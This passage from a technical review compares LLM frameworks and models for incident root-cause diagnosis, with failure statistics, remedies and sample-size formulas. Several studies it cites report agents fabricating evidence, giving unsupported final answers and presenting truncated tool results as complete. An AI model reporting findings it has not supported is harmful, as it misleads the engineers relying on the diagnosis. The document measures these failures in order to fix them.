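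The frameworks also differ in how much they read. The nine rank in nearly the same order by accuracy as by token use (rank correlation 0.85), so a larger token budget might explain part of the lead. It can't explain all of it, because RCLAgent V2 used more tokens than TaskWeaver and scored 12 points lower. In Bi and colleagues' tests, too, the SQL agent averaged 27 model calls per case, while the published multi-step agents averaged between 35 and 50. The frameworks built for diagnosis also kept their own ways of reading telemetry, while the others queried it in SQL.

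The framework had a large effect on the hardest cases, where five links separate the fault from the service that raised the alarm. There were 21 such incidents, judging by the percentages. With Qwen, the OpenRCA agent solved 4 and ThinkDepth.ai solved 12. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai solved 18.

The framework also strongly affected how well an agent explained a correct diagnosis. Among Qwen's correct runs, Edge F1, which measures how well the reported links match the true ones, ranged from 0.15 in mABC to 0.66 in ThinkDepth.ai. Switching the model to Sonnet hardly changed it.

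### Failure profiles

Accuracy doesn't show which failures a framework produces, so Lu and colleagues also compared the mix of failures. On 57 incidents from the RCA100 benchmark, they ran six frameworks with both Qwen and another model, Doubao. For each of the 12 pairings, they took the wrong runs and calculated the share that contained each of eleven failure codes. These eleven numbers form the profile. They compared two profiles, *u* and *v*, by cosine similarity:

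cos(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ *u*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ *v*ᵢ²)

A value of 1 means the failures occur in the same proportions. Similarity averaged 0.950 between the two models in the same framework and 0.767 between different frameworks. An agent's typical mistakes therefore depended more on its framework than on which of these two models it ran.

The second figure slightly overstates the framework's effect, because each pair behind it combines a Qwen run in one framework with a Doubao run in another, so the model changes too. But changing only the model lowers similarity only a little, so most of the drop from 0.950 to 0.767 probably comes from the framework.

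A bigger difference between models lowers the similarity. The published shares for Sonnet and Qwen in ThinkDepth.ai, on RCABench, give 0.91 over the same eleven codes. Cosine similarity also ignores how often failures occur overall, so two agents have a similarity of exactly 1 even if one makes every mistake twice as often as the other.

Lu and colleagues also compared how often the agents made queries of each purpose, and found the opposite pattern. With Qwen, the four general-purpose frameworks had similarities of 0.947 to 0.989 to one another. Sonnet's queries in ThinkDepth.ai had a similarity of only 0.907 to 0.928 to any of them. When the framework leaves the search to the model, the model seems to determine what the agent looks for.

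### The case for the model

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model matters most and the framework hardly at all. From the answers to their written questions on knowledge and reasoning, they estimated each model's ability θ in each scientific domain with a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct answer) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here *b* is the difficulty of a question, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A second statistical model predicted success on the agent tasks from these abilities, the domain and its scope, the framework, and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and scope for 30.1%, and the framework for 1.5%.

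The researchers fitted eight versions of the second model, and in all of them the framework's share was below 4%. However, none of the eight includes a term for the interaction between model and framework. If a framework helps one model and slightly harms two others, its average effect can be small even though the choice matters a great deal for the first. The published scores suggest that this happened. These are plain averages over the 17 combinations of domain and scope:

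| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The model accounts for 77% of the variation among these six averages, the framework for 5% and the interaction between the two for 18%. In the task of placing a molecule on a catalyst surface, GPT-OSS scored 0.00 in ReAct and 1.00 with structured tool calls.

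GPT-OSS seems to have had trouble writing its actions in the form that ReAct required, so that difference is unlikely to reflect reasoning ability. Malformed responses affected 41% of GPT-OSS runs, compared with 0.5% of Claude's, and missing closing tags in ReAct's text format were among the most common errors.

Ríos-García and colleagues also had experts label 773 runs by Claude and GPT-4o in both frameworks, which allows a small crossed comparison of errors related to misreading and incomplete exploration. The table shows how many times the experts applied each label.

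| Label | Claude, ReAct | Claude, tool calls | GPT-4o, ReAct | GPT-4o, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or unjustified content | 53 | 48 | 139 | 28 |
| Reasoning to a wrong conclusion | 319 | 332 | 184 | 138 |
| Final answer without enough justification | 19 | 26 | 57 | 76 |

For each model, the experts applied almost the same total number of labels in the two frameworks, so counts are roughly comparable within a model. Unjustified final answers depended mainly on the model, with GPT-4o giving about three times as many as Claude in either framework. Fabricated content depended on the combination of model and framework. It fell by 80% when GPT-4o moved from ReAct to structured tool calls but hardly changed for Claude. Claude received more labels for wrong reasoning than GPT-4o, but this difference is hard to interpret because Claude also wrote out much more reasoning.

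### Starting from another run's successful steps

If better guidance from the framework could repair an agent's reasoning, starting the agent with steps from a successful run should help. Ríos-García and colleagues tested this by replaying such steps, as they had done with steps from failed runs. They used tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time, repeated the tool calls to get current results, and ran 15 trials in each condition.

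Giving the agent one or two successful steps was enough to raise its success rate above normal when the task was building a machine-learning model. For identifying compounds, identifying ions and planning chemical syntheses, success rose only when the agent received all but the last one or two steps.

The researchers describe this replay as an extreme form of scaffolding and conclude that frameworks can't repair the reasoning. The experiment supports a narrower claim. The first two steps of an investigation are often routine, such as requesting a spectrum, and the agent may have taken much the same steps anyway. Replaying them also leaves the framework unchanged, with no added check on the agent's interpretation, comparison between hypotheses or rule against answering early. Those features might matter in the harder domains, but Ríos-García and colleagues deliberately excluded elaborate frameworks.

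### Failures without an elaborate framework

Riddell and colleagues removed as much of the framework as they could. Their agents worked alone from ready-made alerts and had only simple tools for inspecting the alerts and exploring a map of the system. They compared ReAct with two alternatives. In Plan-and-Execute, the model first writes a plan and then carries it out. In the other, the model received all the alerts and the whole map in a single call.

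The model judge, GPT-5, labelled reasoning failures in 3,073 of the runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. Fabricated evidence, unsupported causal claims and conclusions based on weak evidence were widespread. The single call averaged 4.6 failures per run, compared with 5.1 for ReAct and 4.8 for Plan-and-Execute. These errors therefore occur even without a loop or a controller that reads summaries.

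Agents misread metrics about as often with ReAct as with Plan-and-Execute, and the rate varied little between models. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the models' weak grasp of the domain, which fits the view that misreading is a weakness common to language models. But a shared judge could also produce similar rates, as in Kim and colleagues' study.

Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicted. When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Hard cases could again explain part of the association.

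Even this simple set-up created some errors. The task required three ranked hypotheses, and models that had evidence for only one or two often added a third anyway. The judge then recorded weak evidence that the agent might never have offered if it could have given only one hypothesis.

The study also found that the gap between models depended on the framework. On the GAIA dataset, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 32B were almost equal in ReAct, naming the faulty component first in 33% and 35% of cases. In Plan-and-Execute, the small model fell to 4%, while the large one fell only to 29%. The small model's runs ended in execution errors, such as reaching the step limit, 87% of the time. A framework that requires long plans can therefore make a modest difference in ability look much larger.

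Exploration depended on both the model and the framework. In ReAct, Qwen3 4B used the tools to explore the system map in only 23.4% of its runs, while the other models averaged about 94.5%. Its low rate was mainly due to the model, but switching to Plan-and-Execute more than doubled it, to 49.5%.

The models in this study range from 3 to 104 billion parameters and are much weaker than current ones. On the OpenRCA cases, the best combination put the right component and type of fault among its three hypotheses only 9% of the time. The results show that models can make these errors without an elaborate framework, but not how often current models would.

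### Why the variance shares disagree

A share of variance depends on which models and frameworks the researchers chose. Bi and colleagues ran seven frameworks with both Luna and Flash, which makes this easy to check. The variation in the 14 accuracies can be divided among framework, model and their interaction, and the calculation can be repeated with only the SQL agent and Codex, which both leave the investigation to the model.

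| Frameworks included | Framework's share | Model's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| SQL agent and Codex | 6% | 89% | 5% |

The models, cases and scoring are the same in both rows. Choosing similar models would instead increase the framework's share of the variation. Luna and Haiku score within three points of each other in both the OpenRCA agent and the SQL agent, so comparing only those two would attribute nearly all the variation to the framework.

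Ríos-García and colleagues chose two light frameworks that differ mainly in how the model writes its actions, and three models of very different ability. These choices made it likely that the framework's share would be small. The small share is little evidence about frameworks that restrict which data an agent can read.

Lu and colleagues compare both frameworks and models in one study. Scores across their nine frameworks span 37 points, but the top three are within 2 points of each other, and changing the model in ThinkDepth.ai adds 10.8. A team using the OpenRCA agent therefore has more to gain from a better framework than from a better model, while the reverse is true for a team already using one of the top three.

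The two sets of results are consistent if a framework matters most when it lacks something the model needs, such as a source of data or enough steps. Once the model can query everything and decide when to stop, different frameworks lead to similar searches, and the remaining differences come mostly from the model. However, *Cloud-OpsBench* found that several frameworks using the same model, GLM-5.1, reached similar accuracy but differed substantially in how often they gathered complete evidence and how many tokens they used.

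### Causing an error and failing to catch it

Suppose that an agent misreads its data in a share *m* of runs, and that the framework catches and corrects a share *c* of those misreadings before the answer. The share of runs with a misreading in the final answer is

*r* = *m*(1 − *c*)

Suppose a model misreads the data in 40% of runs in framework A, which has no check, so *r* = 40%. Framework B adds a check that catches half the errors, and *r* falls to 20%. Framework C has no check but presents the data more clearly, so the model misreads it in only 20% of runs and *r* is also 20%. A crossed comparison of final answers would show the same effect for B and C, although only C removed a cause of misreading.

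Counting misreadings at the step where they occur separates the two. The count would be as high in B as in A but lower in C. This bears on the dispute about the source of misreading. Ríos-García and colleagues and Riddell and colleagues used light frameworks with no separate check on interpretation, and their results show that models make such errors on their own. A more elaborate framework could still add errors of its own, for example by passing on a poor summary, or could catch many of the model's.

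The framework's design often shows whether incomplete exploration comes from the framework or the model. FoA and OpsAgent directly cause omissions by putting some data out of the model's reach. ReAct gave Qwen3 4B the tools to explore the system map, so it allowed the omission but did not force it.

### Experiments that remain undone

None of these studies removed the prescriptions from a hand-crafted agent while keeping everything else the same. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio measures how much of an investigation is prescribed, not whether prescribing it lowers accuracy. Codex and FoA also differ in their tools, prompts, roles and stopping rules, and any of these could explain part of the gap.

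A direct test would let the model skip, reorder or add steps in FoA, with the same tools, model and step limit. If accuracy rose close to the SQL agent's, FoA's prescribed steps would be largely responsible for the gap. If accuracy stayed the same, the cause would lie elsewhere in the design. The reverse test would force the SQL agent to follow FoA's generic procedure and record how often it missed evidence it had previously found.

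The studies also don't publish counts of the two failures for each pairing of model and framework. Most of their results by pairing are for accuracy, which combines misreading, incomplete exploration and every other source of error. Lu and colleagues came closest with their labelled runs on RCA100, but they report only how similar the failure profiles are, not the rate of each failure code in each of the 12 pairings. Those rates would show how much the model and the framework each contribute to misreading and to incomplete exploration.

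The crossed comparisons also lack the strongest models. Bi and colleagues could not afford to run the published agents with current frontier models such as Claude Fable or Opus, so they used only Luna, Haiku and Flash. In their data, moving from the OpenRCA agent to a simple framework helped the strongest of these three models least. If that trend continued, a frontier model would lose less in a restrictive framework. But no model can read a log that its framework never retrieves, so some of the loss should remain however capable the model becomes.

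## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

If an agent never retrieved a relevant log, the remedy is to change what it looks at. If it retrieved the log but misread it, the remedy is to improve its knowledge of the data or check its conclusions.

### A data profile and an audit of the draft

DiagGuard is the safeguard that led ThinkDepth.ai to the right storage node. Lu and colleagues designed it from their list of failure codes, and it has two parts.

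Before the agent makes its first query, the Grounder gives it a profile of the data. An agent usually begins by reading table and column names, which give little information about the contents. The profile is meant to help it find sources it might overlook and write queries that match real values.

Before the investigation, the Verifier prompts the agent to check itself for evidence that agents often skip or misread. Once the agent has drafted a diagnosis, the Verifier makes it reconcile the draft with the evidence it has gathered. Neither step uses the correct answer, and Lu and colleagues kept the rules the same in every test.

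Accuracy rose in all 14 configurations they tried, by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. The table shows ten of them.

| Framework | Benchmark | Gain with Qwen | Gain with Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkDepth.ai | AIOps 2025 (400 incidents) | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | RCA100 (57 incidents) | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| GoS | RCA100 | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| OpsAgent | RCA100 | 10.5 | 5.3 |
| mABC | RCA100 | 21.1 | 35.1 |

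The largest gain was for mABC with Doubao, which had the lowest starting score, with only 3.5% of the incidents solved. On 57 incidents, a gain of 3.5 points is two more correct answers, which means little by itself. It is more convincing that all 14 configurations improved. If DiagGuard had no effect and each configuration were equally likely to rise or fall, all 14 would rise about once in 16,000 tries. That figure assumes the configurations are independent, which they are not, because they share incidents.

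Lu and colleagues then tested each part separately, running Doubao in ThinkDepth.ai five times on the 400 AIOps incidents:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per incident | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 43.5% | 177,000 | $0.09 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | 344,000 | $0.17 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | 212,000 | $0.10 |
| Both | 52.5% | 319,000 | $0.16 |

The gain from both parts together is roughly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they correct different errors. The version with only the Verifier used the most tokens and gained the least, so extra computation doesn't explain the result. Using both parts cost about 80 cents per additional correct diagnosis. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet on RCABench cost about $41 per additional correct diagnosis, but the two figures come from different benchmarks and starting models.

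The Verifier resembles the warnings that Kim and colleagues added to their prompt, which produced no meaningful improvement. The two results are compatible because a test on 70 cases would probably not detect a gain of 4 points.

With DiagGuard, agents on RCA100 left a link between services untested in 44.7% of runs, down from 57.3%, and abandoned a source after an error or empty result in 4.7%, down from 15.1%. DiagGuard did not reduce confusion between the two ends of a call, so it is mainly a remedy for incomplete exploration.

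Runs that still failed with DiagGuard had a similar number of failure codes to failed runs without it, averaging 2.82 compared with 3.29. The average for correct runs fell from 0.71 to 0.63. These averages imply that the share of runs that failed fell from about 48% to 35%, which accounts for more than half of the overall drop in codes.

### Rules learned from past incidents

An agent that misreads a metric may need to know what the metric usually looks like under each kind of fault. Gopal and Krishnan tested this by varying only the agent's instructions. A program extracted the anomalous readings once, and every version of the agent received the same tables and the same tools for logs and traces, so any differences in accuracy had to come from the instructions.

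The researchers produced the rules from the audits in which a second agent was given the true cause and reconstructed the evidence for it. A model read the audits of all 70 cases from one deployment of the Market system and proposed 429 rules, and it had to cite a specific reading, log line or trace for each. It then grouped the rules by fault type and merged them into 158. The researchers tested these mined rules on 78 cases from a second deployment, which has the same fault types and runs different copies of the same services.

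They also tried two other sets of rules. Gopal and Krishnan had built one set, called the "hand-written" rules below, with a coding assistant by comparing some of the first deployment's incidents with their labels. A model wrote the other set, the control, using only the list of fault types and metric names. The control shows how much an agent gains from general advice that isn't based on real incidents.

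| Instructions given to GPT-5.2 | Cases solved | Full score |
|---|---|---|
| Five-step procedure, no rules | 11 of 78 | 14.10% |
| Five-step procedure, control rules | 15 of 78 | 19.23% |
| Five-step procedure, hand-written rules | 19 of 78 | 24.36% |
| Five-step procedure, mined rules | 28 of 78 | 35.90% |
| No fixed procedure, no rules | 22 of 78 | 28.21% |
| No fixed procedure, mined rules | 33 of 78 | 42.31% |

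The improvement from no rules to mined rules is statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple tests). The evidence that the mined rules beat the other two sets is weaker, with p-values of 0.06 against the control and 0.24 against the hand-written rules. The mined rules were also based on more labelled cases than the hand-written ones, so their better results don't show that automatic mining is the better method.

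A rule helped in the shipping-service case, where the agent had blamed the checkout service without comparing the two services' disk reads, although the data was available. The hand-written rules define a disk-read fault as more than 100 MB per measurement, sustained over time. Using that threshold to compare the services, the agent noted readings of 2,410 MB and more for the shipping service and only brief bursts of 4 to 31 MB for the checkout service, and it correctly identified the shipping service as the faulty one.

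The control rules often cited the wrong evidence because they relied on general knowledge of faults rather than knowledge of which signals this system produces. In 53 of their 180 citations, the metric never appeared in the table of anomalies, compared with 1 of 168 for the mined rules.

With the mined rules, the agent named the right type of fault in 49.0% of the cases that required it, up from 22.9%. This is Gopal and Krishnan's closest measure to misreading, but the link is indirect because they didn't count misreadings.

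The method depends on past incidents with known causes. Results did not improve for fault types that had appeared in only one or two of the 70 cases, but rose from 25.0% to 57.1% for the others. The test also shows transfer only between two deployments of one system. A team with a different system would need its own labelled incidents, which it could produce by injecting faults into a test copy.

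Rules can also turn right answers into wrong ones. The mined rules fixed 19 cases and broke 2, but on the Bank system the hand-written rules fixed 22 and broke 10. A team should therefore look at both counts, since the net gain doesn't show how many right answers became wrong.

*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes OpsHarness, an outer layer for a general agent, which keeps learning in this way. OpsHarness draws lessons from both correct and failed diagnoses and uses a two-stage check against overfitting. It reached 59.0% first-answer accuracy, a relative improvement of 63.4% over the bare agent, which implies that the bare agent scored about 36%.

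### Removing one bad instruction

The same experiment suggests that a fixed procedure can create errors. The agent had to list the anomalies, group them, analyse each group, select a cause and review the choice. When Gopal and Krishnan replaced these steps with a plain instruction to find the cause, the agent solved 22 cases instead of 11. The p-value was 0.025, but it rose to 0.074 after correction for three such comparisons, so the improvement is plausible but not established.

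Much of the harm seems to come from one instruction in the selection step, to rank candidates by how early their anomalies began. Faults in this benchmark follow one another closely, so the first readings in a half-hour window often reflect the previous fault. Deleting only that instruction raised the number of solved cases to 19. The share of predicted start times that fell exactly on the edge of the window dropped from 53% to 15%, and the typical error in the start time fell from 700 seconds to 34.

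A team that finds such a pattern can try deleting the faulty step before replacing its whole framework with a simpler one. It should also expect remedies to overlap. Removing the procedure gained 11 cases and adding the mined rules gained 17, but doing both gained 22, not the sum of 28. Some of the mined rules were instructions not to prefer the earliest anomaly, so both changes repaired some of the same cases.

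### Checking claims against tool output

Another approach checks the agent's conclusions without changing the agent. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The report is true only if the agent called the email tool, the tool returned three results, and the emails concern the deadline. A program can verify the first two conditions from the trajectory, but the third depends on what the data mean, which is where misreading occurs.

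*AgentLTL* (2026) includes an automatic check that every entity in the final answer appears in an earlier tool output. The check catches an invented server name, but it would pass an agent that blames the wrong server after misreading its metrics.

A second agent can check the meaning as well. In *Nomad* (2026), a verifier splits a finding into smaller claims and makes its own tool calls to support or refute each one, so it can find evidence that the first agent never requested. Its developers chose models that are less prone to hallucination for this role, even if those models reason less well. The extra calls add cost. The finding's score is the average across its claims, so a finding with four true claims and one false one scores 0.8 even if the false claim is the decisive one.

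A checker that sees only what the agent saw can repeat the agent's error. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. When asked for documents from 1920, the search tool stopped at 20 of the 4,772 matches and printed "Found 20 document(s)". Agents could then report that the archive held 20 such documents, and nothing in the output showed that this was wrong.

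Jeffries identified four kinds of misleading output and rewrote each to state what was missing. Three recent models answered the same questions with both versions. Checkers from a different developer than the agent then judged the answers. The last column gives the share of verdicts in which they accepted an unsupported answer based on the original output.

| What the output hid | Unsupported answers, original output | Unsupported answers, clear output | Checkers accepted |
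|---|---|---|---|
| How much text the tool had searched | 100% | 8% | 95% |
| How many results existed | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 92% |
| Which numbering system an identifier used | 100% | 94% | 50% |

Rewriting the output removed most errors in three of the four groups. The clear versions also included some instructions on how to handle the limits, so the experiment doesn't show how much adding the missing facts helped on its own. Labels barely reduced errors with identifiers. The output contained a document number but no scan number, and agents kept presenting the document number as the scan number the user wanted.

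In another test, Jeffries gave checkers 46 false answers. When the checkers saw only the tool output, they accepted 96% of the answers if asked whether they were supported and 98% if asked whether they were correct. After he added the missing facts, they accepted 61% when asked about support and none when asked about correctness. An independent checker therefore needs information beyond the agent's own input, and needs to be asked whether the answer is correct rather than whether it is supported. If a tool hides its limits, fixing the tool is simpler than adding a checker.

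### Training agents to gather and use evidence

Agents rewarded only for correct final answers can stop investigating too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a result from another benchmark, SeekBench, in which 76.5% of runs by search agents trained with reinforcement learning ended in an answer before the agent had enough evidence. Several teams have since tried rewarding the investigation as well as the answer.

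*DataTrace* describes a reward that depends on how much of the true path from symptom to cause the agent inspected. Trained with this reward, a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 29.2% to 36.7% accuracy on about 500 held-out tasks. Among its correct answers, the share in which it had inspected at least half the path rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Training the same model to imitate a fixed set of examples instead lowered its accuracy to 17.1% and that share to 47.9%.

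These gains were unstable. In a second experiment, the researchers repeatedly chose new training tasks on which the model tended to guess. The share of correct answers without enough evidence fell from 51% to 19% after one round of training, rose to 48% after the next, and ended at 33%. On the benchmark's main test, models trained this way improved little, with one going from 58.6% to 60.6% accuracy and another staying at 3.9%.

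The reward can also make an agent more willing to admit that it doesn't know. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, studied agents that search Wikipedia after someone has added many copies of a false claim. Training on correct answers alone cut how often an agent abstained when the evidence had disappeared, from 47% to between 3% and 14%. Their own reward gives 1 for a correct answer backed by the original source, 0 for abstaining when an answer exists, and −λ for a wrong answer. If the agent has the source and is right with probability *p*, answering earns more on average than abstaining when

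*p* − (1 − *p*)λ > 0, or *p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. Yang and colleagues also rewarded the agent for retrieving the source, regardless of what it then answered. Before using these rewards, they trained it on example searches that got past the false copies.

With eight false copies, the trained agents switched to the false claim on 29% to 31% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 30 to 44 percentage points lower than the rates of seven publicly released agents. But the trained agents retrieved the original source in only 26% to 27% of runs. Larger search budgets and forced extra searches did not solve the problem by themselves, because the copies filled the top results.

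Forced searching worked better as part of training in *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (Sarch, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The agents look for small details in a large image by zooming into parts of it. Giving up or answering too soon accounted for 75% of failures in one model and 85% in another. When an agent answered wrongly during training, the program removed the answer, kept the record of the search and made the agent zoom in again. This rescued 18% to 29% of failed attempts, and the model learned from both the failures and the recoveries.

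On the hardest images, accuracy reached 66.0%, compared with 50.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. During training, the program could detect wrong answers, but the agent gets no such feedback in use. Sarch and colleagues therefore also trained it to judge whether to accept its own answer or keep looking. The method also suits images because every zoom can reveal a new region, whereas another web search may return the same misleading pages.

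Diagnosis agents need many solved cases for such training, and a simulator can supply them. For *TRACE* (2026), Sun, Shi and He simulated advertising campaigns with 12 types of outcome, including one in which nothing was wrong. The simulator set the cause in each case, so it could score each diagnosis automatically. They first trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 1,200 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on 4,472 simulated cases.

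| Model | Fully correct | Tool calls per run | Correct when nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 15.9% | 22.1 | 41% |
| After imitation | 63.7% | 10.8 | 76% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 11.7 | 49% |

The trained model beat Claude Opus 5, which scored 68.6%, and made about half as many tool calls as before training. Part of the gain came from format, because the untrained model gave a readable final answer only 53% of the time. Reinforcement learning also made the model report a cause in about half the runs where there was none. In an outage, that error would send engineers to repair something that works. The reward depended only on the final diagnosis, so these results don't show whether the model read its evidence more accurately.

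### From the counts to a remedy

To choose among these remedies, a team can run the same cases with its current model and a stronger one, testing each model in the current framework and a simple one. It then labels both failures in all four combinations and notes where each misreading began. The table lists what to try first, and the team should work from the top because hidden or inaccessible data distort every later comparison.

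| What the labels and the crossed comparison show | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The agent could not query the decisive source, or a tool cut or misdescribed the result | Better data access and clearer tool output |
| The failure becomes rarer in the simple framework with both models | Fewer fixed steps |
| The failure becomes rarer with the stronger model in both frameworks | A new model |
| Omissions stay common in all four combinations | A data profile and an audit of the draft |
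| Misreadings stay common and repeat the same few confusions | Added definitions or rules |
| Misreadings stay common but follow no pattern | A check of each claim against the raw data |

If a failure becomes rarer in only one of the four combinations, the team should adopt that combination rather than rely on the average effect of either change. If a new model and a simpler framework each help, the team can try the cheaper one first. Letting the existing model think for longer is a weaker option because it added little accuracy in Bi and colleagues' tests.

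The two failures may need different remedies in the same agent. Sonnet left far fewer resources unchecked than Qwen but still often confused the two ends of a call. A team facing both failures could switch to Sonnet because it searches more widely, and add a definition of which service's delay each field records, although the effect of adding one is still unknown.

Training makes sense mainly for a team that can change its model's weights and has thousands of cases with known answers. For agents that stop too soon, *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* suggests having an outside program decide whether to accept a candidate, which takes fewer resources than training. Prompting the agent for ideas from other fields changed where its search began, but it still approved its own first candidate until the outside program took over that decision.

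### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a team hopes to raise accuracy from 44% to 54%, about what DiagGuard achieved on AIOps 2025. If each version runs on a separate random set of cases, the number of runs each version needs is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 runs per version. At 83 cents per run, the average in Kim and colleagues' study, both versions together would cost about $650.

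Running both versions on the same cases needs fewer runs, because only cases whose result changes carry information about the difference. If a share *D* of cases changes in either direction and accuracy rises by *d*, the number of cases needed is about

*n* = [1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *d*²)]² / *d*²

In Gopal and Krishnan's comparisons on the Market system, between 18% and 27% of cases changed. With *d* = 0.10, that range requires about 140 to 210 cases, each run once per version. OpenRCA's 335 cases are enough, but the 57 incidents from RCA100 are not. Repeating the same 57 incidents would reduce run-to-run noise, but it wouldn't show how the remedy handles other incidents. The test cases should also differ from those the team used to design the remedy.

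### Counting the failures again

Accuracy can rise while misreadings stay as common as before, as happened with DiagGuard. The team should therefore label both failures again, in both correct and incorrect runs, without telling the labellers which version produced each run.

Errors by a model judge make a real improvement look smaller. If the judge catches a share *s* of misreadings and correctly passes a share *c* of clean runs, the measured fall in the misreading rate is (*s* + *c* − 1) times the true fall. Suppose the true rate falls from 70% to 60%. With a judge that catches 90% of misreadings but wrongly flags 30% of clean runs, the measured rate would fall from 72% to 66%. Detecting the improvement with separate sets of cases would then take about 930 runs per version, compared with 350 if the labels were perfect.

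The failure count should come with a rate per step or per claim, because many remedies make runs longer. DiagGuard raised the average length of a run on AIOps 2025 from 14.1 rounds to 18.7. If each round independently had a 5% chance of a misreading, the extra rounds alone would raise the share of runs with at least one misreading from 51% to 62%.
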